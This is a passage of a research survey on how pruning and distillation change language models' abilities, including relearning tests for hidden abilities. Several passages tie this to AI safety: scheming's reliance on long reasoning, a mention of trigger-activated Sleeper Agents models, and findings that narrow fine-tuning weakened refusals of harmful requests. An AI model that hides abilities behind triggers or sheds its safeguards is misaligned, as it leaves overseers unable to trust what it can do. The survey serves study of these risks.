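This result has held up for the abilities that Jin and colleagues measured, but it doesn't extend to long written reasoning. Some later evidence supports the result. In *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) pruned a 70-billion-parameter model trained to reason in writing. Its score on questions that combine several remembered facts fell from 14% to 6% between 30% and 40% sparsity. On AIME, a difficult high school mathematics competition, its score fell sharply between 40% and 50%. On a simple test about the order of events, it still scored 96% at 60% sparsity, then fell to 16% at 70%. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that scores decline gently on reasoning tests and abruptly on factual questions.

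Other studies have found the opposite order. von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, removed half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with a common method. The model kept 84% of its performance on multiple-choice knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, fell from 77% to 19%.

Multiple-choice questions partly explain this, since recognizing a fact is easier than recalling it. But *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested recall without answer choices and still found that math failed first. At 70% sparsity, an 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K math score fell from 88% to 28%, while its factual recall declined more gradually. Its arithmetic still looked orderly, but in one example the model left out a step of the problem.

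Pruning can harm long answers more than short ones because errors accumulate. If a solution takes 50 steps and pruning lowers the chance of getting each one right from 99% to 95%, the chance of getting all 50 right falls from 61% to 8%. The in-context tasks in the 2023 study needed only short answers, so they avoided this problem.

Which abilities suffer most also depends on the size of the cut, according to *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (2026). The study kept every expert in a mixture-of-experts model but had fewer of them process each token. With six experts per token instead of the usual eight, the model's knowledge scores fell slightly while its math and coding scores held steady. With two, it kept 60% of its score on knowledge questions and 14% on math and coding.

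Designers can make a language model's factual knowledge quite separate from its reading ability. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes a language model with a built-in memory module, which ordinary language models lack. With the module switched off, the model kept only 29% of its score on a trivia test but 93% on a reading comprehension test.

### Fewer layers

Pruning can also remove whole layers. This saves computation on any chip, but it leaves the model fewer sequential steps in each forward pass. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several language models and retrained them on answers written by the original models. Llama-3.1-8B regained about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tests that required it to write out a solution.

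Retraining pruned models on the tested task only partly restored their performance. After full retraining on GSM8K problems, a pruned Llama model scored 52%, compared with 79% before pruning. A pruned Qwen model scored 65%, down from 89%, and a pruned Mistral model scored 11%, down from 46%.

Accumulated errors don't fully explain these losses. When the researchers removed a single layer near the middle of Llama, the model often got even the first token wrong when asked for the answer to sums such as (7 + 5) − 6. Removing certain layers from Qwen made it lose track of parentheses in code. The damage reached basic skills that many longer tasks depend on, though summarization mostly survived the loss of a layer.

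The effect of removing a layer also depends on where it is in the model. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removed layers one at a time and found that looking things up depended mainly on the earliest layers, while math word problems also needed the middle and deep ones. On a single benchmark, only the early layers seemed to matter when the researchers compared the probabilities of the listed answers, but later layers also mattered when the model had to write its answer.

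Von Rad and colleagues compared two models that Nvidia had made by halving Llama-3.1-8B, one with fewer layers and the other with narrower layers. Both then went through the same kind of distillation. The shallower model kept 92% of the original's knowledge but only 47% of its reasoning performance, while the narrower one kept 95% and 61%. A developer who cuts layers to save time may therefore lose reasoning that the service needs while keeping many facts that it doesn't need.

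### Models that find the answer and keep going

Models trained to reason at length can also fail after pruning by never reaching a final answer. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave pruned reasoning models math problems that the original models had solved. When they raised the sparsity of a 7-billion-parameter model from 50% to 60%, the share of attempts that never reached a final answer rose from 4% to 17%, while the share that ended in a wrong answer rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%.

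In 41% of the unfinished attempts at 60% sparsity, the model had already written the correct answer, typically about an eighth of the way through, but kept rechecking or repeating itself until it ran out of tokens. Allowing four times as many tokens produced hardly any more correct answers. The model could still identify a good stopping point when given the original model's reasoning, assigning a high probability to ending where the original had ended. At 70% sparsity, this probability fell to about 4%, so the ability to stop had itself weakened.

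Pruning can therefore make a model smaller but its reasoning longer. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) reports a pruned model that lost 3 percentage points on a standard set of math problems and 14 on AIME. Its reasoning also became longer, most of all on the easiest problems, where it grew from 386 tokens to 799.

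Pruning methods judge which weights matter by using sample text, called calibration data, and the right text reduces the damage. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) used the model's own written reasoning as calibration data and kept up to 95% of the model's accuracy on math and coding at 50% sparsity. Much of what looks like a natural order in which abilities are lost may therefore reflect the researchers' choice of calibration data.

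### Choosing what to keep

Developers can also use calibration data to tell a pruning method what the task is. *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses it to prune for a chosen language, subject area or type of task. The method, Cus-Prun, measures how much each neuron affects its layer's output on documents of the chosen kind. If the developer specifies a language and a subject, it removes only neurons that matter little for either. The table compares scores on the target tests with scores on general tests of science, math and knowledge.

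| Model and target | Share removed | Target tests | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, one of three languages | 25% | 46.7 → 38.9 | 64.1 → 51.4 |
| Llama3-8B, one of four subject areas | 25% | 59.8 → 53.2 | 64.1 → 51.4 |
| Mistral-12B, Chinese medicine | 25% | 50.6 → 48.7 | 59.3 → 52.4 |
| Llama3-8B, a mix of targets | 45% | 59.7 → 50.6 | 63.1 → 48.4 (knowledge only) |

General ability fell further than the target ability in every case, but most of it survived. The Chinese medical model kept 96% of its target score and 88% of its general score, so it is a smaller general model tilted slightly toward medicine. The selection rule partly explains why so much general ability survived. The documents that represent Chinese cover many subjects and those that represent medicine cover many languages, so neurons with broad uses tend to stay. Zhao and colleagues count the surviving general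 ability as a success, since they weren't trying to remove it.

Mixture-of-experts models should be easier to narrow, because their designers already divide much of the network into parts, called experts, that a developer can delete. Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, removed half the experts from a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model, using calibration data that was 70% coding. The model solved 89.6% of the problems on one coding benchmark, compared with 89.0% before, but lost 4.5 points on a broader one. Its off-task abilities declined more. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5.2 to 12.0 on general conversation but barely changed on code.

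They were not cleanly separate from coding, though. Jha also tried keeping the experts most distinctive to coding, meaning those with the highest ratio of importance for code to importance for general text. The resulting model solved only 20% of the coding problems, compared with 31% for a model with randomly chosen experts. This rule had discarded experts that are important for every kind of text. A coding specialist apparently needs those experts more than the ones that mostly handle code.

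Random selection did badly here, unlike in the Python experiment, but Jha gave these models no recovery training. When a model with only a quarter of its experts was retrained for a few hours on prompts that were 30% general, its general perplexity fell from 30.9 to 9.4 and its coding improved. The best selection method differed between models. The rule that worked best on Qwen lowered the main coding benchmark score of a Gemma model from Google by 16.5 points, while another rule caused no detectable loss.

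Selecting for math gives similar results. On one Qwen model, *OMP-MoE* (2026) reports a GSM8K score of 90% with half the experts removed, compared with 89% for the full model. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) found that the side effects of selecting experts for math instead of general text varied by model. One model did worse on general multiple-choice tests. Two others did worse at common sense but, at 50% pruning, much better on a broad test of academic knowledge. Selecting experts for one ability can evidently preserve others that were not selected for.

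Martin and colleagues removed half the experts from GPT-OSS-20B, using translation examples in German, Japanese, Bengali and Egyptian Arabic to choose which ones to remove. Average translation quality fell only from 0.942 to 0.930. Quality was preserved about as well in Russian, Spanish and Mandarin, which were not used to choose the experts. A model pruned on translation out of English could still translate into English.

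Heavier pruning worked less well. With three quarters of its experts removed and some retraining, the model still had 6.6 billion parameters and scored 0.902. NLLB-200 scored higher with half as many parameters, though the two scored about the same on a newer test. When a task has plenty of its own data, a model built for it can therefore match or beat one cut out of a general model.

Firms that want to save memory may not need to remove any weights, because quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. In Jha's tests, a full model at about 3 bits per weight took up less memory than a half-pruned one at 8 bits, did as well on one coding benchmark and did better on the other. Pruning worked better only when memory was so tight that the full model would have had to go below 3 bits. Von Rad and colleagues found that quantized models kept at least 97% of their performance on knowledge tests,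 though they lost more on difficult reasoning. Pressure to use less memory may therefore make a model's weights less precise before it narrows the model's range of abilities.

General-purpose pruning removes the abilities that are most easily damaged, whether or not the customer needs them. Mild cuts often affect recalled facts first, and severe cuts, especially to the number of layers, affect long written reasoning most. Unneeded abilities go first only when the developer prunes for a specific task, and even then, those that rely on the same parts of the model as the task tend to remain.

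Pruning easily damages long reasoning, which elaborate scheming would depend on. This offers little protection if a service's own task requires long reasoning, because its developer will notice the damage and prune less, choose better calibration data or retrain the model until it can reason well again.

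## Do small distilled models lose general reasoning?

Unlike a pruned model, a distilled student usually starts as a separate model from its teacher, so its abilities depend on any earlier training and on the teacher outputs it learns from. Some researchers report that distilled models lose general ability, and others that distillation is the best way to make a small model reason. Both findings can be true because a distilled model differs from its teacher in size, training method and training data, and each difference has its own effects.

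### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

where zᵢ is the score of token i and τ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. At a temperature of 2, they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. A higher temperature makes the less likely tokens count for more.

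In the original form of distillation, the student model learns from the probabilities that the teacher model assigns to each possible answer, called soft targets. An ordinary training label gives only the right answer, while soft targets also include the teacher's probabilities for the alternatives. If the teacher gives a headline a 70% chance of being about product safety and a 25% chance of being about regulation, the student learns that the two categories are similar.

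Training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities:

KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's. If the student gives the three tokens above 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1, the divergence is about 0.18. It reaches zero only when the probabilities match. Because pᵢ multiplies each term, the student loses most by giving a low probability to something the teacher considers likely.

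Like the ordinary training loss, the divergence does not penalize parameter count or running time. It is also computed only on the text in the training set. If none of that text requires French, forgetting French does not lower the student's loss, but changes made for other reasons can damage its French without raising the loss.

In a now-common variant, the teacher writes out its reasoning and the student trains to predict that text, one token at a time. The developer needs only the text, so the teacher and student can come from different firms. Averaged over many samples, this training minimizes the same divergence at a temperature of 1, because each token appears in the teacher's text as often as its probability implies. However, developers often keep only solutions that reach the right answer, so the student imitates only the teacher's successful attempts.

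The Chinese company DeepSeek popularized this method in 2025 with R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), DeepSeek collected R1's correct solutions to a large set of problems and used them to fine-tune six Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters.

### Three causes of loss

If a student does worse than its teacher, at least three causes are possible, and each needs its own comparison.

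- **The student is smaller.** Researchers can compare models of different sizes that had similar training.
- **Imitation is a harmful way to train.** They can train two copies of one model on the same questions, one by imitation and one by reinforcement learning.
- **The training data is narrow.** They can keep the student, the teacher and the number of examples the same and change only the subject.

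Testing the same student model before and after distillation rules out size as the cause of any change, but does not separate the effects of imitation and narrow data. In 2023, Fu and colleagues found that small models trained on a larger model's reasoning gained mathematical ability but lost general ability. This early result did not separate the effects of size, imitation and narrow data.

### Before and after

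In *Open Thoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about seven billion parameters, on 1.2 million solutions written by the larger QwQ-32B, and compared its test scores before and after. About 70% of the solutions were to math problems, and the rest were to coding and science problems. The smaller model's average over 12 tests rose from 24% to 55%, compared with 64% for QwQ-32B. Its score fell only on multiple-choice questions from a very hard exam, from 12.7% to 10.2%. QwQ-32B scored 10.3% on those questions.

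This is a large gain in reasoning, but nearly all of the tests covered the same subjects as the training. Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) provide a less familiar kind of problem in *SLR*. In each problem, the model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and must write a rule, in the form of a short program, that tells them apart. The problems have 20 levels of difficulty, and a model's score is the sum of the fractions it solves at each level, so a perfect score is 20.

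Distillation improved Llama-3.3-70B's reasoning. The original model scored 5.6, and the version that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored 8.8. On the second easiest of four groups of levels, the distilled version solved 67% of the problems and the original solved 22%. But the distilled version's output was less reliable in form. Only 75% of its rules were valid programs, compared with 100% of the original's.

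A smaller distilled model had mixed results on questions about family relationships. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 25.5% over six versions of the test, and its R1-distilled counterpart averaged 23.0%. The distilled model did much better on the two versions that test longer chains of relatives, scoring 24% or 25% compared with about 10% for Llama. It did worse on the other four, including one where it scored 23% and Llama scored 43%.

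The gains may come partly from making more attempts at each problem. *ReJump* (2025) compared original, teacher and distilled models on math problems and on a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The distilled models had picked up their teachers' pattern of reasoning. Each of their attempts was less likely to succeed than an original model's, but they made more attempts, and more varied ones, and so got more final answers right. A distilled model may therefore use fewer parameters but more tokens.

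### How much depends on size

Alibaba's Qwen3 models are a fair test of the effect of size, since they come in a wide range of sizes and *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that Alibaba distilled the smaller ones. The table shows the models' scores on the train problems with written reasoning switched on.

| Parameters | Score out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.9 |
| 4 billion | 6.9 |
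| 8 billion | 7.6 |
| 14 billion | 7.5 |
| 32 billion | 9.0 |

The ability to reason about unfamiliar rules nearly disappears below two billion parameters, but the 4-billion-parameter model does almost as well as the 14-billion-parameter one and better than the original Llama-3.3-70B. Much of its performance comes from writing at length, since it scores 4.1 with written reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, it wrote about 20 times as many tokens as the Llama model over the whole test, yet cost less than half as much to run at listed prices.

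Small and large distilled models also fail in different ways, according to Helff and colleagues. Very small ones, such as Llama-3.2-1B, often fail to form a general rule. Asked what makes a train eastbound, they may name a particular car from the example instead of a property that any car could have. The distilled 70-billion-parameter model attempts complicated reasoning but often loses track. It was right in 96% of the shortest tenth of its outputs and in none of the longest 30%.

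Helff and colleagues interpret the long outputs as derailed reasoning. Difficulty probably also explains some of the pattern, because models write more and make more mistakes on harder problems, and the comparison did not control for difficulty. They also describe both kinds of model as distilled, so the contrast between them shows the effect of size but not of distillation.

### Imitation or reinforcement learning?

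Imitation usually works better than reinforcement learning alone for training small models in the kind of reasoning their teacher demonstrates. *Scale or Reason?* cites DeepSeek's finding that a distilled model averaged 71.6, compared with 58.5 for its counterpart trained only by reinforcement learning. Mistral found a smaller gap, 60.7 to 58.9, with a 24-billion-parameter model.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests that small models can carry out good reasoning strategies but have trouble discovering them. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does occasionally. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and training uses groups of eight attempts, more than 99% of the groups contain no success to reinforce. Distillation avoids this problem by giving the model a teacher's successful solutions to learn from.

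Other abilities can decline, though. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of imitation in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* by training two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same math questions. One copy imitated correct solutions from a 32-billion-parameter teacher model, and the other wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the answer was right. The table gives average scores in percent.

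| | Math | Other reasoning | Tasks needing little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Both methods improved reasoning outside math (science, coding, planning and medicine), except that imitation lowered the coding score from 29.7% to 21.9%. But imitation more than halved the average on the last group of tasks, which included following instructions, answering questions in a conversation and judging how long everyday events take. The two copies were the same size and saw the same questions, so neither the student's small size nor the narrow set of questions can explain the difference between them.

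Some of this loss may come from how the model answers rather than from reduced ability. In one test, the model must judge whether a passage contains invented claims, a yes-or-no question on which random guessing would score about 50%. The model scored 36% before training and 2% after imitation training. A score that far below chance suggests it had stopped giving answers in the form the test requires.

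Huan and colleagues argue that imitation disturbs a model's internal workings more than reinforcement learning does. Their measure of this disturbance supports the claim on math questions, where it was 19.2 after imitation and 8.5 after reinforcement learning. But it was nearly the same, at 38.2 and 36.9, on the tasks that need little reasoning, where the scores differed most. The models' outputs are better evidence, because imitation changed the probabilities of the words they wrote much more than reinforcement learning did. Under reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own writing, which keeps it closer to its earlier behavior.

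*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found a similar pattern in models with four and seven billion parameters. Models trained with reinforcement learning generalized well across subjects, while models trained on the same data by imitation sometimes lost abilities they already had.

The pattern has exceptions. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trained models as customer service agents for a shop and then tested them in other settings. Plain reinforcement learning consistently made the models worse in those other settings. A newer form of distillation improved two Qwen3 models and avoided serious losses in a Llama-based model. Forgetting therefore depends on how developers carry out either method, and training on a fixed collection of another model's text seems to be a risky form of distillation.

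### Narrow data

The experiments by Guha and colleagues also let us compare training subjects. At one stage they trained the same student separately on 31,600 examples from each subject, always with R1 as the teacher. Each figure in the table is an average over two or three tests.

| Training examples | Coding | Math | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3 | 46.3 | 29.3 |
| Coding only | 27.2 | 54.7 | 46.5 |
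| Math only | 14.9 | 64.8 | 46.7 |
| Science only | 9.0 | 54.5 | 49.7 |

Training on examples from any of the three subjects raised scores in both math and science. A student trained only on coding solutions scored 46.5 on science, nearly as high as one trained on science. Coding scores improved only when the examples included code, and science examples cut them roughly in half. Something about long written reasoning evidently carries over between subjects, but the ability to write working programs can decay when training leaves it out.

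Narrow training can strengthen general ability. Helff and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on problems about trains, using the correct rules as the target. Its score on those problems rose from 3.8 to 8.7. Its score also rose from 10% to 42% on similar problems about houses, which it had never seen, and from 43% to 60% on high school statistics. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge from dozens of subjects, it rose from 63% to 66%. The researchers trained only a small add-on and froze the original weights, which may have limited forgetting.

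Training on social reasoning did not generalize in this way. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, including their false beliefs, and any system that deceives people would need it. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three sets of stories and conversations. They used reinforcement learning, not distillation, so imitation played no part in the results.

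Training on one of the sets raised the score on new questions of the same kind from 27% to 91.5%, and training on another raised it from 44% to 83%. The researchers trained a model on each of the seven combinations of the three sets, then tested every model on a fourth set they had not used in training. The original model scored 59% on the fourth set, and the trained models scored between 57% and 62%.

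The models had apparently learned patterns specific to particular datasets. One dataset asks about beliefs nested inside other beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks. The original model did worse on the deeper questions. After training on questions up to three levels deep, the model got 73% of the one-level questions right and 94% of the four-level ones, which it had not been trained on. Someone who understood beliefs would be unlikely to do better as the nesting got deeper. The stories come from templates, and the model probably found a pattern in them that helps more on deeper questions.

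Sarangi and Salam tested no larger model, so their experiment can't establish that small size was the reason. Training on one kind of social reasoning didn't improve the broader skill, but the model kept the ability it already had on the fourth set.

### Undistilled models fail too

Distilled models can score well on average and still fail when the details of a problem change. Guha and colleagues gave several reasoning models six versions of one simple word problem. The versions differed in details such as the numbers but were solved the same way. OpenThinker-32B, a distilled model from their project, was nearly always right on two versions and almost always wrong on a third.

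The swings were about as wide in QwQ-32B and another model also trained with reinforcement learning, so imitation alone can't explain the brittleness. They were much narrower in OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o3-mini. The distilled models still did better on average than models without reasoning training. The seven-billion-parameter distilled model made more mistakes overall than the 32-billion-parameter one.

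Models trained without a teacher can be far more brittle. For *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, with the intermediate step written out.

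The models were right every time on combinations they had trained on. When trained on three of the four possible combinations and tested on the fourth, which moves letters twice, they got 0.01% right. They wrote the intermediate step correctly but got the final answer wrong. The researchers report the same general trend in models of up to 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on a tiny share of examples of the new combination, around 0.015%, was enough for a model to learn it quickly.

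Larger general models have similar limits. On the hardest train problems, GPT-5 solved 46% and GPT-4o solved none, though these results only cover models released by the end of 2025. A distilled model that fails on something unfamiliar may therefore share a weakness with other language models. To show that distillation caused the failure, researchers need a similar undistilled model that succeeds on the same task.

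### Distilling for a single task

A small student model can outperform its teacher on one narrow task. Guha and colleagues had the teacher, R1, classify 2,000 US Supreme Court opinions as liberal, conservative or neither, five times each, and kept the answers that agreed with the majority. Training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on those answers raised its accuracy from 27% to 82%, compared with 74% for R1. Majority voting had removed some of R1's errors from the training data.

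That experiment measured only the target task. Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026), at Nvidia, also measured what happened off it. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, they started with Qwen3-32B and trained students to sort financial headlines into 35 categories, such as lawsuits, mergers and data breaches. They varied four things:

- the number of training headlines, up to 400,000
- the size of the student, down to 16% of the teacher and in some runs to 5%
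- whether the student learned only the teacher's labels or also its written reasoning
- whether they pruned the student in one step or several, with distillation after each

The students were pruned copies of the teacher, with fewer and narrower layers. In the main method, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every token of the reasoning and the label, with each part counting for half of the loss. Without this weighting, the few label tokens had little effect on the loss next to hundreds of reasoning tokens, and the student did not reliably learn to classify. Temperatures above 1 made the students much worse.

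The table shows results for a model shrunk to 16% of its full size in four equal steps. The task score is F1, which combines the share of items in each category that the model finds with the share of its predictions that are right, on a scale from 0 to 1. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU and about 10% on MMLU-Pro.

| Model | Headlines (F1) | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
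|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.00 | 83.6 | 65.5 |
| Full size, distilled | 0.85 | about 82 | 57–59 |
| 79% of parameters | 0.77 | 76.5 | 54.2 |
| 58% | 0.75 | 62.1 | 33.9 |
| 37% | 0.62 | 40.9 | 14.0 |
| 16% | 0.78 | 26.9 | 9.0 |

The smallest student had lost essentially all the general knowledge that these tests measure, but its score on headlines was only 0.07 below that of a full-size model with the same training. The dip at 37% varied between runs and disappeared after the next round. In another schedule, the task score fell to 0.10, probably because the model stopped writing its labels in the required format, but the score recovered after the next round.

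The teacher gets a perfect task score of 1.00 only because its own quick answers served as the answer key. The students trained on labels the teacher chose after reasoning at length, which don't always match its quick answers. The training data also grew from 25,000 headlines to 200,000 in the later steps, which helped the smaller students keep up.

Gradual pruning improved the task score but had little effect on general knowledge, as measured by MMLU. Pruning to 16% of the teacher's size in one step gave an F1 of 0.71, while doing it in four steps gave 0.78. The task score did not drop much until the student was cut to 5% of the teacher's size, or about 1.6 billion parameters, where it fell to 0.64.

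Narrow training alone was not enough to cause the loss, since the full-size model trained on the same 200,000 headlines and lost less than two points on MMLU. Small size alone doesn't explain it either. The student at 58% still had 19 billion parameters, plenty to hold the knowledge it lacked, yet it scored 62% on MMLU, about the same as the 63% that Helff and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B, which has fewer than half as many parameters.

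Together, though, pruning and narrow training were very destructive. Pruning damaged the whole model, and training on headlines then repaired mainly the abilities used for that task. A student model trained on headlines, half the size of its teacher, kept about 61% of the teacher's MMLU score, whereas Nvidia's general-purpose versions of Llama-3.1-8B, also cut to half size, kept over 90% of the original's knowledge.

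The form of the training text also mattered. Cutting the model in half, before any distillation, reduced its MMLU score to 40%. Students that learned from written reasoning recovered some of the lost knowledge, even though all of the reasoning was about financial headlines. Full distillation on labels alone lowered the score further, and the drop grew with the number of headlines. An explanation of why a headline describes a merger contains far more ordinary language and knowledge than a label does. A developer who trains a model to reason for a product may therefore restore general abilities too.

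### What shrinks, and why

Small distilled models usually do not lose general reasoning. From about four billion parameters up, distillation usually improves reasoning even in subjects missing from the training examples, though the gains can be brittle. The losses are in other areas and vary enormously in size. In the headline experiment, broad knowledge dropped by 2% in a full-size student and fell to the level of guessing in a student one-sixth that size. In the 14-billion-parameter model that imitated math solutions, performance on everyday language tasks fell by more than half, though some of that drop may only reflect a change in the form of its answers.

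Irrelevance to the task only partly explains why a model loses an ability. It leaves the ability unprotected, but something else has to damage it, such as pruning or a change in how the model writes. The full-size headline student kept nearly all of the abilities MMLU tests, though its task didn't need most of them. This fits Drexler's claim only loosely, because training didn't penalize the model for keeping them.

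Training can also weaken an ability that is useful to the developer if the training examples leave it out. Guha and colleagues tested whether their models refused harmful requests, such as for help with cybercrime. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave fully harmful answers to 14.5% of them. After distillation on math, coding and science, with no safety examples, the figure rose to 55.5%. Sarangi and Salam started from the same Qwen model, and its broader ability to reason about other people's beliefs stayed about the same after their narrow training. Narrow training can therefore weaken a safeguard more easily than an ability that a deceptive system would need.

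## Are unneeded abilities deleted or only hidden?

A low score on an off-task test shows only that a model didn't use an ability on that test. The ability may still be in the weights. The model may have stopped answering in the form the test requires, as the model that imitated math solutions apparently did. Or it may use the ability only when a trigger appears, like the *Sleeper Agents* models.

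Drexler's argument requires unneeded abilities to be deleted, not just hidden. A hidden ability takes few resources to keep, and anyone who can fine-tune the model may be able to bring it back.

### The relearning test

Researchers check for a hidden ability by briefly training the model on examples of the missing skill and measuring how fast it improves. They then give the same training to a control model that never had the skill but is otherwise as similar as possible. If the first model recovers the skill in 30 steps and the control needs 3,000, most of what the skill depends on must have survived. If both learn at the same pace, the first model has kept nothing that helps it relearn the skill through this training.

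Fast relearning is weak evidence that an ability was only hidden, unless the model is compared with a control that never had it. A model that has lost its French will still learn French faster than a random network, because it knows English. The retraining also has to be brief, since the control eventually catches up.

How fast a model relearns an ability depends on the learning rate and the training examples, so Lee, Foote and colleagues (*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, 2025) tried several learning rates and reported the fastest recovery. Even so, relearning tests show more reliably that an ability remains than that it is gone, because different training might have recovered more of it.

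### Fine-tuning adds a thin layer

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer that had learned to count the a's in a string of letters but had rarely been trained to count the b's. They fine-tuned it to count b's, using strings that always contained one more b than a. The model could therefore get the right answer by counting the a's as before and adding one.

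That seems to be roughly what it learned. When Jain and colleagues deleted 5 to 15 neurons, the model went back to counting a's and got worse at its new task. They could also still recover the number of a's from the model's internal activity with a simple classifier. They call the added part a "wrapper" around an ability that is still intact.

Relearning was often fast. Models that had practiced counting b's before fine-tuning regained the old skill within 100 to 1,000 steps, even if they no longer showed it at all. Models that had hardly practiced it took about 3,000 steps. A control that had learned only to count b's took 4,500 steps and needed a higher learning rate.

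The researchers repeated the test on language models that write children's stories. They first trained the models to include features such as foreshadowing or a plot twist, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. The table shows how often a classifier found a twist in the models' output during retraining on stories with twists.

| Steps of relearning | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
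| Model fine-tuned to avoid twists | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Model that never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The two models looked the same before relearning, but after 30 steps the first wrote nearly twice as many twists as the control. The control had caught up by 3,000 steps. The classifier found twists in 12% of the control's stories from the start, which probably reflects chance and classifier errors. Two other ways of training twists away were less effective even before relearning, leaving twists in 31% and 44% of stories.

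Wrappers seem to result from the low learning rates used in fine-tuning, which are typically 10 to 1,000 times lower than in the original training. At the highest of these rates, Jain and colleagues sometimes found deeper changes. The classifier recovered the old count less accurately, and when the fine-tuning strings offered no shortcut, one model changed which letters it attended to.

Lee and colleagues later found hidden abilities under much stricter conditions. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically, even on Korean. But when both models were then trained on Korean for up to 500 steps, the bilingual one learned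 it much faster. An experiment in which a model was trained to forget multiplication and division gave the same result.

Fine-tuning can thus make a model behave as if it lacked an ability without removing the ability. Safety training is fragile because its changes are similarly shallow. Jain and colleagues warned that developers could strip away a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on an unrelated task. Consistent with that warning, Guha and colleagues found that a model gave more harmful answers after they distilled it on math, coding and science.

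### Reinforcement learning changes fewer weights

Reinforcement learning seems to change a model's weights even less. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of ten public models before and after this kind of training and found that between 68.5% and 96% were effectively unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went through more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, 86% were unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

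Part of this comes from rounding. These models store weights in a 16-bit format, where a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001, so changes much smaller than that are lost. But supervised fine-tuning is subject to the same rounding, so the difference between the two methods still needs an explanation.

Mukherjee and colleagues think few weights change mainly because the model usually trains on its own attempts, or on text close to what it would write anyway, so small adjustments are enough. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers also changed few weights. Penalties that hold a model close to its earlier behavior made little difference.

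Counting changed weights gives only indirect evidence about abilities. The changes were spread across nearly all the layers, so they could in principle disrupt any ability. Supervised fine-tuning changes most weights and can still leave seemingly lost abilities intact, as the relearning tests show. The better evidence is behavioral, such as the losses that Huan and colleagues saw after imitation but not after reinforcement learning.

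Imitation doesn't always cause such losses. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on a game in which the player sees three numbers that follow a hidden rule and proposes other triples to discover it. Models tend to propose triples that fit their current guess, which rarely reveals whether the guess is wrong. The researchers prompted a model to try opposites instead, collected 72,000 of its turns, and trained student models to play that way without the prompt. Some students learned from a larger model and others from their own prompted outputs.

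The students got better at the game, and their scores on GSM8K, the school math test, fell by at most 2%. This is a narrow check because math problems require much the same step-by-step reasoning as the game. The training helped on harder math. Given up to five more tries after a wrong answer, the trained 8-billion-parameter model solved 60% of one set of competition problems, compared with 33% for the original. A relearning test was unnecessary because the models still showed their math ability.

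### A student that starts from scratch

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both begin with weights that already contain the unwanted ability. Lee and colleagues also trained a student that started from random weights to match the English-only model, as they had done with the bilingual model. The two students ended up behaving almost alike, but the new one, which had never known Korean, learned it about as slowly as the English-only model did.

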